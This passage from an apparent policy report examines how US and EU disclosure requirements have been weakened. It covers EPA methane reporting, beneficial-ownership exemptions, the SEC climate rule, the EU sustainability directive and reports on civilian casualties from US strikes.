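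The dispute is about how companies calculate their methane emissions. They have mostly counted their equipment and multiplied by a standard leak rate for each valve or pump. This method can miss a large leak from a broken part, and aircraft and satellite surveys have repeatedly found more methane than it predicts. In May 2024 EPA revised Subpart W to close some of these gaps. Among other changes, it required companies to report large one-off releases and let them use more direct measurements.

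The companies expected the revision to make them look worse. At a private trade meeting in 2023, an energy analyst called it a "major PR headache" and asked how companies would explain the new numbers to investors. In 2025 an industry consultant predicted that some companies' reported methane would rise to four to ten times its old level. Another consultant, speaking in spring 2026, expected an increase of about 16%. Both consultants expected an increase, but their forecasts are too far apart to show how much methane the old method missed. In July 2026 the gas producer EQT named the new rule as one reason its reported emissions had risen.

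Reporting more methane could also cost a company money. In 2022 Congress created a charge on excess methane emissions, starting at $900 a ton, and used Subpart W reports to calculate it. In March 2025 Congress used the Congressional Review Act to overturn EPA's rule for collecting the charge, and in July it postponed the charge itself until 2034. EPA then treated the postponement as a reason to suspend most oil and gas reporting until 2034 as well, although Congress had not ordered it to stop collecting the data. Linking the reports to a charge gave the figures financial consequences, but it also made the reporting easier to suspend once the charge was postponed.

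Companies nevertheless had several reasons to want some kind of federal programme, including the tax credit for carbon capture. Section 45Q of the tax code lets a company claim up to $85 for each ton of carbon dioxide it captures and stores underground. The tax authorities need proof that the gas has stayed there. For ordinary storage sites, Treasury rules require a monitoring plan that EPA has approved under the reporting programme. (Companies that inject the gas to force out more oil can use a different standard.) If EPA ended the programme without a replacement, companies could struggle to claim credits worth many millions of dollars.

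In December 2025 the Treasury reduced this problem by offering a temporary alternative for gas stored that year. If EPA did not open its reporting system in time, a company could rely on certification by an independent engineer or geologist. This helps the companies but weakens one of their reasons for defending the programme. It does not benefit the public, because only the tax authorities see the certificates.

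Foreign customers give some companies another reason to want the program kept. The National Association of Manufacturers (NAM) had asked for the 2026 delay, but its *EPA Pushes Back GHG Reporting Deadline as It Contemplates the Program’s Future* warns that repeal could take away a vetted reporting route for companies that do business overseas. A gas exporter whose buyers ask about emissions is better off with a figure EPA has checked than one it calculated alone.

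The climate communication researcher Edward Maibach gave Santarsiero a less generous explanation. He thinks oil executives will always prefer weak rules they already meet to no rules, because opposing all rules would make them look untrustworthy. This is compatible with the other explanations, since a company may need an official figure for its tax return or its customers and still want that figure to be low. There is also a fair case against some of the revisions, because a formula that gives a higher number isn't necessarily more accurate. But the private remarks about investors suggest the industry was worried about more than accuracy.

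The episode casts some doubt on the theory that a disclosure requirement is safer when companies are willing to disclose. Organised groups of users and some of the companies that had to report supported the programme, yet EPA still proposed to end almost all of it. But EPA has missed its own target for finishing the repeal. Industry support may have contributed to the delay, but so may the 50,000 comments, the risk of losing in court or a shortage of staff, and the public record does not show which mattered most. The companies' support was also narrower than it first appeared, because they defended the reports' existence but resisted a change that would have made them more complete.

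### The states' replacements

Several states already required large emitters to report or have started to. California has collected reports since 2009, and Columbia Law School lists Massachusetts, New Jersey and Washington among the states that have adopted or advanced similar programmes. New York's Department of Environmental Conservation issued the most ambitious recent rule, which took effect on December 25, 2025, with the first reports due on June 1, 2027. Its threshold is 10,000 tons a year, compared with the federal 25,000, and the rule also covers out-of-state suppliers that sell energy into New York.

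Opponents sued twice within five months. On April 9, 2026, the American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's main trade association, argued in a state court that the department had exceeded its powers under New York's 2019 climate law. On May 14, the attorneys general of Iowa and Missouri and a business group filed a federal case, *Iowa v. James*. They object that suppliers outside New York would have to register with its officials, set up monitoring and pay outside firms to verify their figures. They claim this violates the dormant commerce clause, a doctrine that limits how far one state may burden trade with the others. They also argue that the rule violates due process and that federal law pre-empts it.

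According to Columbia Law School, the commerce claim may be hard to win. In 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California law on the sale of pork even though it affected farms across the country. The companies challenging California's climate disclosure laws have also lost a similar claim. A state rule that survives the commerce claim could still be struck down on the other arguments.

New York weakened the programme before either court had decided, and more than a year before anyone had to file a report. Governor Kathy Hochul, a Democrat whose party usually defends climate disclosure, proposed changes to the climate law in March, and the legislature approved a package on May 27. The package exempts out-of-state fuel suppliers from reporting the emissions from producing and transporting their fuel, which removes part of what the plaintiffs in *Iowa v. James* challenge. Suppliers of electricity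 from other states must still report. Emissions from burning wood, crops and biogas will appear separately, outside the main programme.

Some states also want companies to report their total emissions, which would partly make up for losing the climate rule that the Securities and Exchange Commission proposed to rescind in May 2026. But California has delayed the first deadline under its version, SB 253, by three months (Johnson, 2026, *California delays emissions reporting deadline by 3 months*). A company-wide total would not show the public what any one plant emits.

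State programmes have their own laws, but they also depend on the federal programme. Columbia Law School notes that states use its procedures and data in their rules, and companies use them to calculate their own totals. If EPA stopped maintaining the common methods, each state would have to update them itself or copy another state's, and figures from different states could become harder to add together. The largest gap would be in states without their own programme. Texas, whose plants report the most greenhouse gas emissions of any state, has no comparable reporting requirement.

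## What happened to corporate and financial disclosure?

The EPA could propose to end greenhouse gas reporting because the Clean Air Act allows it to collect the figures but does not clearly require it to. A reporting duty that a legislature has explicitly ordered should be safer, but in practice its safety depends on how much discretion the legislature leaves to the agency that carries it out.

Between 2010 and 2024, the United States and the European Union created four large reporting duties for companies. Congress ordered oil and mining companies to report what they pay to governments, and later ordered millions of small companies to tell the Treasury who owns them. The SEC decided, without a specific order from Congress, that listed companies should report on climate risks. The European Union required about 50,000 companies to report on their social and environmental effects. All four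 duties have since shrunk, each through a different process.

### Oil and mining payments: a duty that came back smaller

In many countries rich in oil or minerals, citizens cannot find out how much foreign companies pay their government, which makes it easier for officials to steal the money. Section 1504 of the Dodd-Frank Act, the July 2010 financial reform law, was meant to change that. Senators Benjamin Cardin, a Democrat, and Richard Lugar, a Republican, sponsored the provision. It required the SEC to write a rule within 270 days that would make listed oil, gas and mining companies report their payments every year, for each project and each government.

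The SEC missed the deadline and finished the rule in August 2012, after the charity Oxfam America sued it over the delay. The rule covered payments of $100,000 or more by about 1,100 companies. The American Petroleum Institute and the US Chamber of Commerce challenged it, and in July 2013 a federal judge in Washington vacated it for two reasons. The SEC had wrongly assumed that the statute required it to publish each company's full report. It had also not justified its refusal to exempt payments in countries that banned disclosure, which the companies said were Angola, Cameroon, China and Qatar.

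Despite both mistakes, the SEC still had the power to require public reports. It could issue much the same rule again with better reasons, and it did so in June 2016, after Oxfam had gone back to court to get a timetable. By then the EU and Canada had similar rules, and several large European oil companies were already publishing their payments.

The 2016 rule lasted less than eight months. The new Congress overturned it under the Congressional Review Act, by 235 votes to 187 in the House and 52 to 47 in the Senate, and President Trump signed the resolution on February 14, 2017. Supporters of the repeal cited the SEC's upper estimate of the cost, about $590 million a year, and said American companies would give useful information to foreign rivals that did not have to report. Defenders of the rule replied that many of those rivals did have to report, under the European and Canadian rules.

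But the resolution cancelled only the rule. Section 1504 still required the SEC to write a rule, while the Congressional Review Act now barred it from writing one that was "substantially the same" as the cancelled one. The SEC took almost four years to find a version that satisfied both laws, and adopted it in December 2020 by three votes to two.

The 2020 rule mainly changed the meaning of "project". Under the 2016 rule, a project was roughly one contract or licence, so a reader could compare a payment with the terms of a particular deal. Now a company can count all its work on the same resource, by the same method, in the same province or state as one project. A suspicious payment for one oil licence can go unnoticed in the total for all the company's onshore wells in the province. The 2020 rule also exempted smaller and recently listed companies, and let others leave out payments that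 a foreign law or an old contract forbade them to disclose. The first reports came due in 2024, fourteen years after Congress asked for them.

Still, the reports did come due. The president who signed the 2017 resolution was in office when the SEC restored the reporting requirement, and his appointees voted for it. They had little reason to do so except that the statute required it. The statute did not keep the reports detailed, however. It also did not make the SEC act quickly, because an agency that misses a deadline usually faces nothing worse than a lawsuit seeking a new one.

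### Company ownership: from 30 million companies to 28,000

Until recently, people could generally set up an American company without telling any government who owned it, and criminals used anonymous shell companies to launder money. The Corporate Transparency Act became law in January 2021 as part of a defence bill that Congress passed over President Trump's veto. Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies* (2026) describes how the act was then almost entirely undone.

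The act requires a company to report its "beneficial owners", the people who exercise substantial control over it or own at least 25% of it. The company must give each owner's name, date of birth, address and the number of an identity document such as a driving licence. The reports go to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a Treasury bureau that tracks illicit money. Police and other authorised bodies can consult them under strict conditions, but the public cannot.

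Companies began filing in January 2024. The duty covered more than 30 million domestic companies, according to *Petition for Writ of Certiorari Before Judgment* (Grossman, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026), a filing by lawyers for some of the act's opponents. Most of these companies were very small. Regulators usually exempt small companies, but doing so here would have defeated the act's purpose, because a shell company typically has no staff and little income. Congress instead exempted many large businesses.

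Small-business groups sued, and in March 2024 a judge in Alabama held that Congress had no power to pass the act. The government appealed, but the Treasury gave the opponents most of what they wanted before the appeals court ruled. On March 2, 2025, it announced that it would not fine domestic companies that failed to report (CU Times, *Treasury Suspends BOI Reporting, Credit Unions See Short-Term Regulatory Win*, 2025). On March 26, it published an interim final rule that exempted all domestic companies from reporting (FinCEN, *Beneficial Ownership Information Reporting Requirement Revision and Deadline Extension*, 2025).

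The Treasury based this on the last exemption in the act's list. After naming 23 kinds of exempt business, the act lets the Treasury secretary exempt "any entity or class of entities" whose reports "would not serve the public interest" and would not be "highly useful" to national security, intelligence and law enforcement agencies fighting financial crime. The attorney general and the secretary of homeland security must agree.

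All three officials agreed that reports on American companies met both conditions. *Brief for the Respondents in Opposition* (Sauer, McArthur and colleagues, 2026), which the government submitted to the Supreme Court in August 2026, links the decision to the administration's policy of removing unnecessary burdens on business. It says that foreign companies with foreign owners must still report because they pose greater risks. Yet it also quotes a House report from before the act, which said that police, banks and anti-corruption groups saw anonymous companies as a primary obstacle to tackling financial crime. The brief does not explain why officials now see little use in information that Congress considered so valuable.

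The exemption also leaves an obvious gap because it depends on where a company was formed. A foreign criminal who sets up a company in Delaware doesn't have to report anything, but would have to if they formed it abroad and then registered it to do business in Delaware.

FinCEN issued a final rule on August 11, 2026, effective three days later. It kept the exemptions and added a few. FinCEN expects the rule to cover about 28,000 foreign companies in the first year, and says the annual cost of reporting will fall from about $9 billion to about $22 million. That saving is much larger than EPA could claim for greenhouse gas reporting. The $9 billion averages about $300 for each of 30 million companies, and businesses that had nothing to do with money laundering paid nearly all of it. That is a serious argument against the act, but Congress could have weighed it when it decided to cover those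 businesses.

### Can an exemption cover almost everyone?

Fennemore's *FinCEN's CTA Exemption* (2026), a law firm's analysis, asks whether an agency can in effect cancel the main part of a law by calling the cancellation an exemption. The Treasury says it can because the act, according to the final rule, "expressly gives the Secretary broad authority to exempt" (Thomson Reuters, *Domestic Entities Off the Hook for Beneficial Ownership Reporting Under Final Rule*). Sauer and colleagues insist that the exemption does not amend or repeal the act, since the act itself provides for exemptions.

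On October 27, 2026, the attorneys general of 20 states and the District of Columbia asked a federal court in Oregon to strike down both the interim and the final rule, arguing that FinCEN has rewritten the act. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Leads Lawsuit Against Trump Administration Rule* (2026) puts the share of businesses now exempt at 99.9%, which is consistent with the government's figures. The states' argument is easy to understand, because "class of entities" is a strange way to describe nearly everyone the law was written for, and Congress would hardly have listed 23 careful exemptions if it had expected another to cover almost everyone else. But the act sets no limit on the size of a class, and the two conditions require judgments about policing and security, which courts are often reluctant to second-guess.

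The act's supporters include more than the states, as the title of the FACT Coalition's *Senators, Law Enforcement Groups, and Transparency Advocates Condemn Final Rule* (2026) indicates. The coalition campaigns against financial secrecy. The groups that objected are organised users of the reports, but few can show the public what they have lost, because the reports were confidential.

FinCEN has also said that by February 2027 it will delete the data it holds on the people and companies that are now exempt. The deletion may matter more than the exemption, because a later Treasury secretary could withdraw the exemption but would then have to collect millions of reports again, and could not recover ownership data for companies that had closed in the meantime. *Shall Be Maintained*, a newsletter essay by davidlopezkurtz, contrasts the plan with a clause of the act that requires FinCEN to keep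 a company's information for at least five years after the company ends. The states make a similar argument from federal record-keeping law and want the court to stop the deletion while the case runs. Sidley's *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN’s Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule* (2026) says it is unclear whether FinCEN has already started deleting the data.

Some of the act's opponents were not satisfied either. After an appeals court overturned the Alabama ruling in December 2025 and upheld the act, the National Small Business Association asked the Supreme Court to strike it down so that no future administration could apply it to domestic companies again, according to Law360's *Corp. Transparency Law Unconstitutional, Justices Told*. The government defended the act, though it had exempted domestic companies, and complained of the group's "refusal to take 'yes' for an answer".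 It told the Court that companies could sue again if a later administration withdrew the exemptions. On October 5 the Court declined to hear the case. The House Financial Services Committee had also scheduled a bill to repeal the act, according to Leddy's *Group Urges Supreme Court to Hear Corporate Transparency Act Case*. These efforts suggest that opponents did not expect the exemption to be permanent.

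### The SEC climate rule: abandoned before anyone reported

The SEC proposed its climate rule in March 2022 and received more than 24,000 comments, according to Newsday. It adopted a weaker version on March 6, 2024, by three votes to two. *From the Tragedy of the Horizon to the Tragicomedy of Climate Disclosure*, an essay from the EDHEC Climate Institute, a research centre at a French business school, says the SEC removed the most disputed parts to limit opposition and help the rule survive in court, although institutional investors had strongly backed them. The best known of these parts would have required companies to report emissions by their suppliers and customers.

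The remaining requirements were still substantial. Nearly all listed companies would have had to describe climate risks that were material to their business. "Material" is a legal term for information that a reasonable investor would consider important in deciding whether to buy or sell. Larger companies would also have had to report their own emissions and those from the energy they bought, if material. Companies would have had to report some of the costs of storms, floods and other severe weather in their accounts.

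Despite the concessions, opponents sued in several courts, and on April 4, 2024, less than a month after adopting the rule, the SEC suspended it until the courts had ruled. On March 27, 2025, under new leadership, the SEC voted to stop defending it. If the court had then struck the rule down, the SEC would not have had to justify a repeal or respond to comments. But in September 2025 the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court in charge of the case, put it on hold and said it was the SEC's job to decide whether to repeal, change or defend its own rule.

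So the SEC had to use a slower process. On May 29, 2026, it voted unanimously to propose rescinding the whole rule. Columbia Law School points out that only three commissioners were in office, all Republicans, and that the president had nominated nobody for the two seats that normally go to Democrats.

The SEC's proposal, *Rescission of Climate-Related Disclosure Rules* (2026), argues first that the agency never had the authority to adopt the rule. The Securities Act of 1933 lists 32 items a company must disclose when it offers shares to the public, including its business, its debts and its directors' pay. The SEC may add other information that is "necessary or appropriate in the public interest or for the protection of investors". In 2024 the SEC thought these words were broad enough to cover climate risks. It now says anything it adds must be comparable to the items Congress listed. It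 also relies on the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect Congress to clearly authorize an agency before it decides something of great economic and political importance.

Columbia Law School warns that this argument could also open other disclosure requirements to challenge, because companies must now disclose many things that nobody in 1933 had thought of. A court ruling that accepted the argument would also bind later commissions, the same risk that EPA's narrow reading of the Clean Air Act creates.

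The SEC says it would rescind the rule even if it had the authority. It objects that the rule imposes the same detailed list of disclosures on very different companies and costs more than the information is worth. West Kentucky Star's *Financial officers applaud climate rule rescission* gives an estimate of more than $7.9 billion in savings, which a group of state financial officers welcomed. The rule never took effect, so this is mostly money that companies have not yet spent. The SEC adds that companies must already discuss climate risks that materially affect them, under its 2010 guidance, and that investors can ask for more.

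Columbia Law School replies that the 2024 rule was itself based on materiality. This is true of its central parts, though not all of them. The rule required companies to describe how their boards oversaw climate risks whether or not those risks were material, and it mostly used a fixed 1% threshold for weather costs. The SEC's complaint about those parts is reasonable, but it could have removed them and kept the rest.

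Investors mainly object to the idea that they can simply ask companies for the information. Nina Chen, the senior climate finance officer for New York City's comptroller, told Chemnick (2026), in *Public pension managers urge SEC against scrapping climate disclosures*, that a large pension fund can have its asset managers question companies, but that this is costly and inefficient. Her office helps to run five retirement systems. Someone with a few hundred shares couldn't even do that. Answers given to different investors are also hard to compare, which is much of the reason for having a standard form.

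The comment period closed on August 3. Holland &amp; Knight (2026), a law firm, expected a final vote later in the year and advised companies not to dismantle their preparations too early, partly because California has its own climate reporting laws. The vote does not appear to have happened by early December. A lawsuit is likely once it does, and Law360's *SEC Climate Rule Reversal May Spark Fresh Lawsuit* reports that investor advocates already doubt that the reversal is legal. Meanwhile, the suspension has the same practical effect as repeal, since no company has ever had to file a report under the rule.

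That probably weakened its defence. Pension funds, which are among the best organised users a disclosure duty could have, were asking for information they had never received in this form. They could say how they expected to use it, but couldn't point to a bad investment it had helped them avoid.

### The European Union: higher thresholds under the same leadership

The Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive became EU law at the end of 2022. It required companies to report both how climate change and other social and environmental problems might affect their business, and how their business affected people and the environment. The EU calls this "double materiality". The second requirement goes well beyond anything the SEC proposed, because it covers effects that may never cost investors money.

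The directive was to apply in stages to about 50,000 companies. The previous law, from 2014, had covered fewer than 12,000. A company counted as large, and so had to report, if it exceeded two of three fairly low limits: 250 employees, €50 million in turnover and €25 million in assets.

In February 2025 the European Commission proposed a package called Omnibus I to simplify EU laws. In April 2025 the EU postponed the reports for most companies by two years. Directive (EU) 2026/470, adopted in February 2026, then limited reporting to companies with both more than 1,000 employees and more than €450 million in turnover. Columbia Law School says the package may cut the number of companies covered by 90%, to about 5,000. That would be fewer than the 2014 law covered, though the remaining companies must report more than that law required.

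The Commission proposed the directive in 2021 and later proposed to cut it, both under the same president, Ursula von der Leyen. The weakening began before the European elections of June 2024. According to EDHEC Climate Institute, the Commission pared down the detailed reporting standards in July 2023, further than its own expert group had advised.

The elections mattered because they moved the European Parliament to the right. According to EDHEC's essay, which strongly favours sustainability reporting, centre-right parties then adopted some of the far right's positions, while oil companies, business federations and several large member states pressed for cuts. The Commission gave competitiveness as its reason and cited a September 2024 report by Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank. The essay's account is that Draghi had not called for deregulation. This reading is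 a little generous to the directive, since Draghi described the EU's sustainability reporting rules as a major source of regulatory burden.

The process drew objections as well as the result. In November 2025 the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, found that the Commission had committed maladministration in preparing the package, including by rushing it through without properly assessing its effects. The finding did not bind the Commission, and lawmakers reached a deal within two weeks. The same push for simpler rules has delayed parts of the EU's AI Act.

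The EDHEC Climate Institute, which supports disclosure, also argues that governments spent a decade requiring ever more climate reporting because this was easier than raising carbon prices or ending fossil fuel subsidies. When emissions did not fall enough, it says, opponents could present the reports as expensive and useless. Meanwhile, the reports had begun to put pressure on the companies with the highest emissions, which gave those companies a reason to fight them. Both parts of this explanation are plausible, and they resemble Pozen's account of how a disclosure requirement loses supporters without winning over opponents. But the essay offers little evidence to separate the effect of disappointment from that of lobbying, and medium-sized companies' complaints about the length of the reports may explain as much of the rollback as either.

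### How much does a statute protect?

The table below shows how much each duty has shrunk. For the two climate and sustainability duties, the "before" column counts the companies that would have had to report once the rules applied in full.

| Duty | Who ordered it | Covered before | Covered after | How it shrank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payments to governments | Congress, with a rule to be written by the SEC | About 1,100 companies | Fewer, with small and newly listed companies exempt | A court ruling, then a vote of Congress |
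| Company ownership | Congress, with a power for the Treasury to exempt | More than 30 million domestic companies | About 28,000 foreign companies | Exemption by rule |
| Climate risks | The SEC | Virtually all listed companies | None while the rule is suspended | Suspension, end of legal defence, proposed repeal |
| EU sustainability | The EU's legislature | About 50,000 companies | About 5,000 | Higher thresholds in a new directive |

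Among the disclosure duties that had taken effect, the one in the Corporate Transparency Act was cut most, measured by the share of companies released. Congress had ordered that disclosure by statute, the strongest legal basis short of the Constitution, yet in March 2025 the Treasury went from a press announcement to an exemption for every domestic company in less than four weeks. Ending the climate rule, which no statute specifically required, has taken the SEC more than a year and a half so far.

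The SEC also had some power to exempt companies from reporting their payments to governments, and it did so for small companies and for conflicts with foreign law. But that power came from general securities law, and section 1504 itself did not authorize the SEC to exempt "any class" of company. An SEC that disliked the requirement could narrow and delay it, but it would have struggled to exempt everyone and still say it had issued the rule Congress ordered.

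The Treasury could use this power only if two conditions were met and two other departments consented. That was a weaker safeguard than it might seem, because the same president can dismiss the heads of all three departments. The power would have been harder to use if someone outside the administration had to confirm that the conditions were met, or if the act had capped how many companies the Treasury could exempt.

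The statute still has some value, because a future Treasury secretary could restore the duty by withdrawing the exemption, without going back to Congress, as the small-business group feared. European supporters of the old thresholds would need a new directive, and a future SEC that wanted climate reports would have to write a new rule and defend its authority again. If the Oregon court rules for the states, the act could apply to domestic companies sooner. If it rules for the Treasury, a law that requires companies to report but lets an agency exempt any class of them will protect the reports only as long as the agency wants them.

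## What happened to reporting on military strikes, surveillance and cyberattacks?

Officials who have to report on their own government's security operations can argue that publishing more would help an enemy. Two requirements to count the civilians killed in American strikes covered overlapping subjects in the same years, but one came from an executive order and the other from a statute. Comparing them is a rare chance to see how much a requirement's legal basis matters when officials can make that argument.

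### Counting civilian deaths

In July 2016 President Obama signed Executive Order 13732. Section 3 required the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the country's intelligence agencies, to publish an annual summary, due May 1, of US strikes on terrorist targets outside "areas of active hostilities". The summary had to include estimates of how many combatants and civilians the strikes had killed. It covered mostly drone strikes in countries such as Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia, including CIA strikes, which the government rarely acknowledged.

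The first summary came out the same day. It reported 473 strikes between January 2009 and the end of 2015 and between 64 and 116 civilian deaths, according to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn. Several outside groups counted more civilian deaths, but the government gave only totals, so nobody could tell which strikes the counts differed on.

ODNI released a second summary on January 19, 2017, the day before Obama left office (Intelligence Community News, *ODNI releases summary of information about counterterrorism strikes*). It was the last one under the order. The Trump administration ignored the May 2018 deadline (Bloomberg News, *Trump cancels report on civilian deaths in drone strikes*, 2019), and on March 6, 2019, Trump revoked section 3 of the order with Executive Order 13862.

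The White House justified this by pointing to a newer reporting requirement that it considered similar. Section 1057 of the defence authorisation act for 2018 requires the Secretary of Defense to report to Congress by May 1 each year on civilian casualties from US military operations. The argument was sound for military strikes, because the statute requires more information than the order did, including the date and place of each incident. But the campaign group Human Rights First replied that the statute covers only the military, whereas the order had covered strikes by every part of the government. CIA strikes therefore dropped out of the public figures. Rita Siemion, a lawyer at the group, told PBS that the loss was especially worrying if, as news reports suggested, the administration had also loosened its standards for drone strikes outside war zones.

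Congress tried to fill the gap in December 2019 by putting the all-agency report into law, in section 1723 of the next defence act. R Street Institute's *Letter re NDAA Lethal Targeting Provisions* (2019) had asked for this in August, arguing that openness about lethal force makes government action more legitimate. R Street is a free-market think tank, so the demand did not come only from the left. According to the Center for Civilians in Conflict's *Reference Guide*, section 1723 also made the Pentagon explain any differences between its figures and those of outside groups, but it required reports only until 2022.

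Representative Jason Crow's 2023 *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 118–10* would have extended the reporting requirement to 2027 and required publication of the report's unclassified version, but the full House never voted on it. Just Security's *Civilian Protection Gains Stagnate in FY24 House NDAA* called the expired report the "only window" into civilian harm caused by agencies such as the CIA.

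| Duty | Legal basis | Strikes covered | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-agency summary | Executive order, 2016 | Military and CIA, outside war zones | Ignored in 2018, revoked in 2019 |
| Pentagon report (section 1057) | Statute, 2017 | Military only, everywhere | Still published in 2026 |
| All-agency report (section 1723) | Statute, 2019 | Military and CIA, outside war zones | Expired in 2022 |

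The comparison favours statutes, but secrecy may also explain the difference. CIA strikes are more secret than military ones, so the order might have been the first to go whatever its legal form. Section 1723 helps to separate these explanations because it gave the all-agency figures a statutory basis. The president who had revoked the order signed the section into law, yet it lasted about as long as the order had, because Congress gave it a short sunset clause and then did not renew it.

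Section 1057 also began with a sunset clause. Its original text, reprinted in an early report (Department of Defense, 2019), ended the reporting duty after five years. Congress later extended this to seven years, which would have run out in December 2024, but the Pentagon has continued to report under the section since then.

### What the surviving report contains

The Pentagon's report for 2025 is dated August 6, 2026, more than three months after the deadline. The report for 2022 came out almost a year late, according to Just Security's *For Another Year, DoD Fails to Make Condolence Payments*. In 2021 Congress withheld a quarter of one budget for the defence secretary's office until the Pentagon released an overdue policy on civilian harm, but it has not attached the same condition to the yearly report.

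The administration published the figures late, but it did publish them, even though they reflected badly on it. The *Annual Report on Civilian Casualties in Connection with United States Military Operations* (2026), from the Department of War (formerly Defense), lists 153 civilians killed and 243 injured in 2025, compared with two killed and two injured in 2024. Three air strikes on Yemen in April caused all the 2025 casualties, including 80 deaths at the port of Ras Isa. The publication of these figures is the best evidence that the statute matters, because under the revoked order the same administration could have published nothing, as it did in 2018.

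Officials still have a lot of control over what goes into the count. The Intercept's *Total Whitewash* (2026) cites the Yemen Data Project, a monitoring group, which found that at least 238 civilians died in the Yemen campaign. The Pentagon had 15 more incidents there under review in February 2026, so its figure may rise. It also counted no civilian casualties from its strikes on alleged drug boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific, which killed more than 120 people in 2025. The Pentagon leaves out people who lose civilian protection by taking part in hostilities, and the administration calls the people on the boats "narcoterrorists". Using that label, the Pentagon left most of the year's disputed deaths at sea out of the report without any change to the law.

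The report has also become less detailed. A 2022 amendment requires separate figures for men, women and children. The previous edition, the Department of Defense's *Annual Report on Civilian Casualties in Connection with United States Military Operations* (2025), identified the two people killed in 2024 as a man and a child. The new edition gives no breakdown for any of the three Yemen strikes. Its figures for Saada are also inconsistent, with 68 dead and 47 injured near the city in the table, but 47 dead and 68 injured in the text.

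The careless editing may reflect a larger problem. The Pentagon has cut the staff who investigate these cases. One official told The Intercept that the civilian harm team at Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, had shrunk from ten people to one. According to The Intercept (2026), the Pentagon's inspector general found in May 2026 that the department had stopped funding its database on civilian harm and had lost or reassigned many of the people who did this work. The next report, due in May 2027, must cover the war with Iran. Congress can require a report every year, but the report will list few incidents and look reassuring if hardly anyone investigates them.

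The Pentagon has a reasonable case for trusting its own figures over outsiders', since it has flight records and intelligence that they lack, and some groups rely heavily on press reports. But its investigators did not visit the Yemen sites or interview witnesses, because the area was contested, and outside evidence has corrected its count in Somalia. After civil society groups sent in new evidence about a 2018 strike at El Burr, Africa Command reopened the case and found that the strike had killed a teenage boy as well as the woman and child it had already acknowledged. Corrections like this are possible because the statute requires a list of incidents, while the order required only totals, which the groups could not have checked. The Pentagon can still keep the report from the public if the secretary certifies in writing that publication would threaten national security.

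Cost is a poor reason to cut the report. The Pentagon put the cost of the 2018 edition at $37,400 and the latest at about $2,450. Those figures almost certainly don't include the investigations, but the military also uses the investigations for other purposes.

### Reports that ended by default

In December 1995, Congress passed the *Federal Reports Elimination and Sunset Act of 1995*, which abolished or changed over 200 reports that Senator Carl Levin called "outdated or unnecessary" in the U.S. Senate debate. Section 3003 also ended every regular report to Congress listed in House Document 103-7, unless Congress acted to keep it. The cut-off date eventually became May 15, 2000, according to Budget Counsel's *Title 31, U.S. Code (Selected)*.

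This meant that a report's supporters had to assemble a majority to save it, whereas normally a report continues until a majority votes to end it. For many reports nobody tried, including a detailed account of the National Zoo's expenses, which Congress had required since 1894, according to CustomsMobile.

The burden argument for the act is easy to accept in the case of the zoo. Officials were spending time on documents that Congress had stopped reading, and Congress would probably never have finished repealing them one by one. But the act also shows why the people who write the reports shouldn't decide which ones to drop. It told the president to list wasteful reports in the budget. The resulting list, *Identification of Unnecessary or Wasteful Reports*, named over 400, and the White House compiled it from the agencies' own submissions. When Congress passed a follow-up law in 1998, it abolished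 120 reports and modified 11, less than a third of the number on the list. Some of the others may have survived only because Congress lost interest, but the agencies plainly wanted to drop more reports than Congress was willing to give up.

Reports that people read closely fared better. On May 2, 2000, Congress kept the yearly statistics on police wiretaps, less than two weeks before the requirement was due to end. The Federal Reserve's twice-yearly report on monetary policy lost its legal basis, but Congress restored it that December. Congress saved a report on pollution in estuaries in 2002 but did not save several on Social Security until 2004, as CounselStack's *31 U.S.C. · Chapter 11* shows.

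Few, if any, government documents could interest more people than the Social Security reports, yet Congress took almost four years after the cut-off to protect them. So unless readers know the expiry date in advance, letting a report expire by default is not a fair test of whether anyone values it. The test is especially harsh for reports that matter mainly after something has gone wrong, because they may have few readers until then.

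### Surveillance statistics

The wiretap statistics cover ordinary criminal investigations. Figures on intelligence surveillance came much later, after Edward Snowden, a National Security Agency contractor, leaked details of the agency's programmes in 2013. The intelligence agencies began publishing yearly statistics voluntarily in 2014, and the USA FREEDOM Act of 2015 made most of them compulsory. The Director of National Intelligence must publish the number of court orders and the estimated number of targets under each of the main surveillance powers.

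These reports continued through the first Trump administration, and the 2024 figures came out on schedule in spring 2025, after Trump had returned to office. They show, for example, that the number of foreign targets under Section 702, which lets the government collect foreigners' messages without individual warrants, rose from 89,138 in 2013 to 291,824 in 2024.

The most influential figure was the number of times the FBI searched the Section 702 data for Americans' information, although the 2015 act had exempted the FBI from counting these searches. The intelligence director's office published the number anyway in 2022, reporting up to 3.4 million searches for the previous year. Critics of the programme cited it constantly when Section 702 came up for renewal, and in 2024 Congress tightened the rules on such searches. The FBI reported 5,518 for 2024, although part of the fall came from a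 change in how it counts.

The agencies resist disclosing more, citing secrecy and practicality. In 2017 the intelligence director, Dan Coats, declined to estimate how many Americans' messages the government collects under Section 702, saying a reliable count was infeasible. Officials also argued that analysts would have to examine people's communications more closely to find out who was American. Privacy groups answered that a small sample would be enough, and would intrude much less than leaving the scale of the collection unknown. Technology companies may publish the number of national security demands they receive only in broad ranges. Twitter sued to publish exact numbers and lost on appeal in 2023, after the government argued that adversaries would learn from them which services it was watching.

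The legal requirement is probably not the only reason these statistics survived. Yearly totals reveal little about any one operation, so the argument for keeping them secret is weak. Section 702 also expires unless Congress renews it, so the agencies have to keep asking for the power and need some evidence that they use it responsibly. That makes them more willing to report than the CIA was about its strikes.

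### Cyberattacks: a duty that waits for its rule

In May 2021 criminals attacked the operator of the Colonial Pipeline with ransomware, and the company shut down the pipeline, which carries much of the fuel for the US East Coast. No general federal law required companies to report such attacks to the government. Congress responded in March 2022 with the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act. It requires operators in sectors such as energy, water and health care to tell the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) about a serious incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing it has happened, and about a ransom payment within 24 hours.

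But Congress left CISA to define which companies and incidents the act covers, and nobody has to report until CISA's final rule takes effect. CISA proposed a rule in April 2024, so the final version was due by October 2025. In September 2025 the administration moved its target to May 2026. Even on that timetable, companies would not have had to file anything for more than four years after the act. The statutory deadline did little to speed up CISA, as with the SEC and its rule on oil and mining payments.

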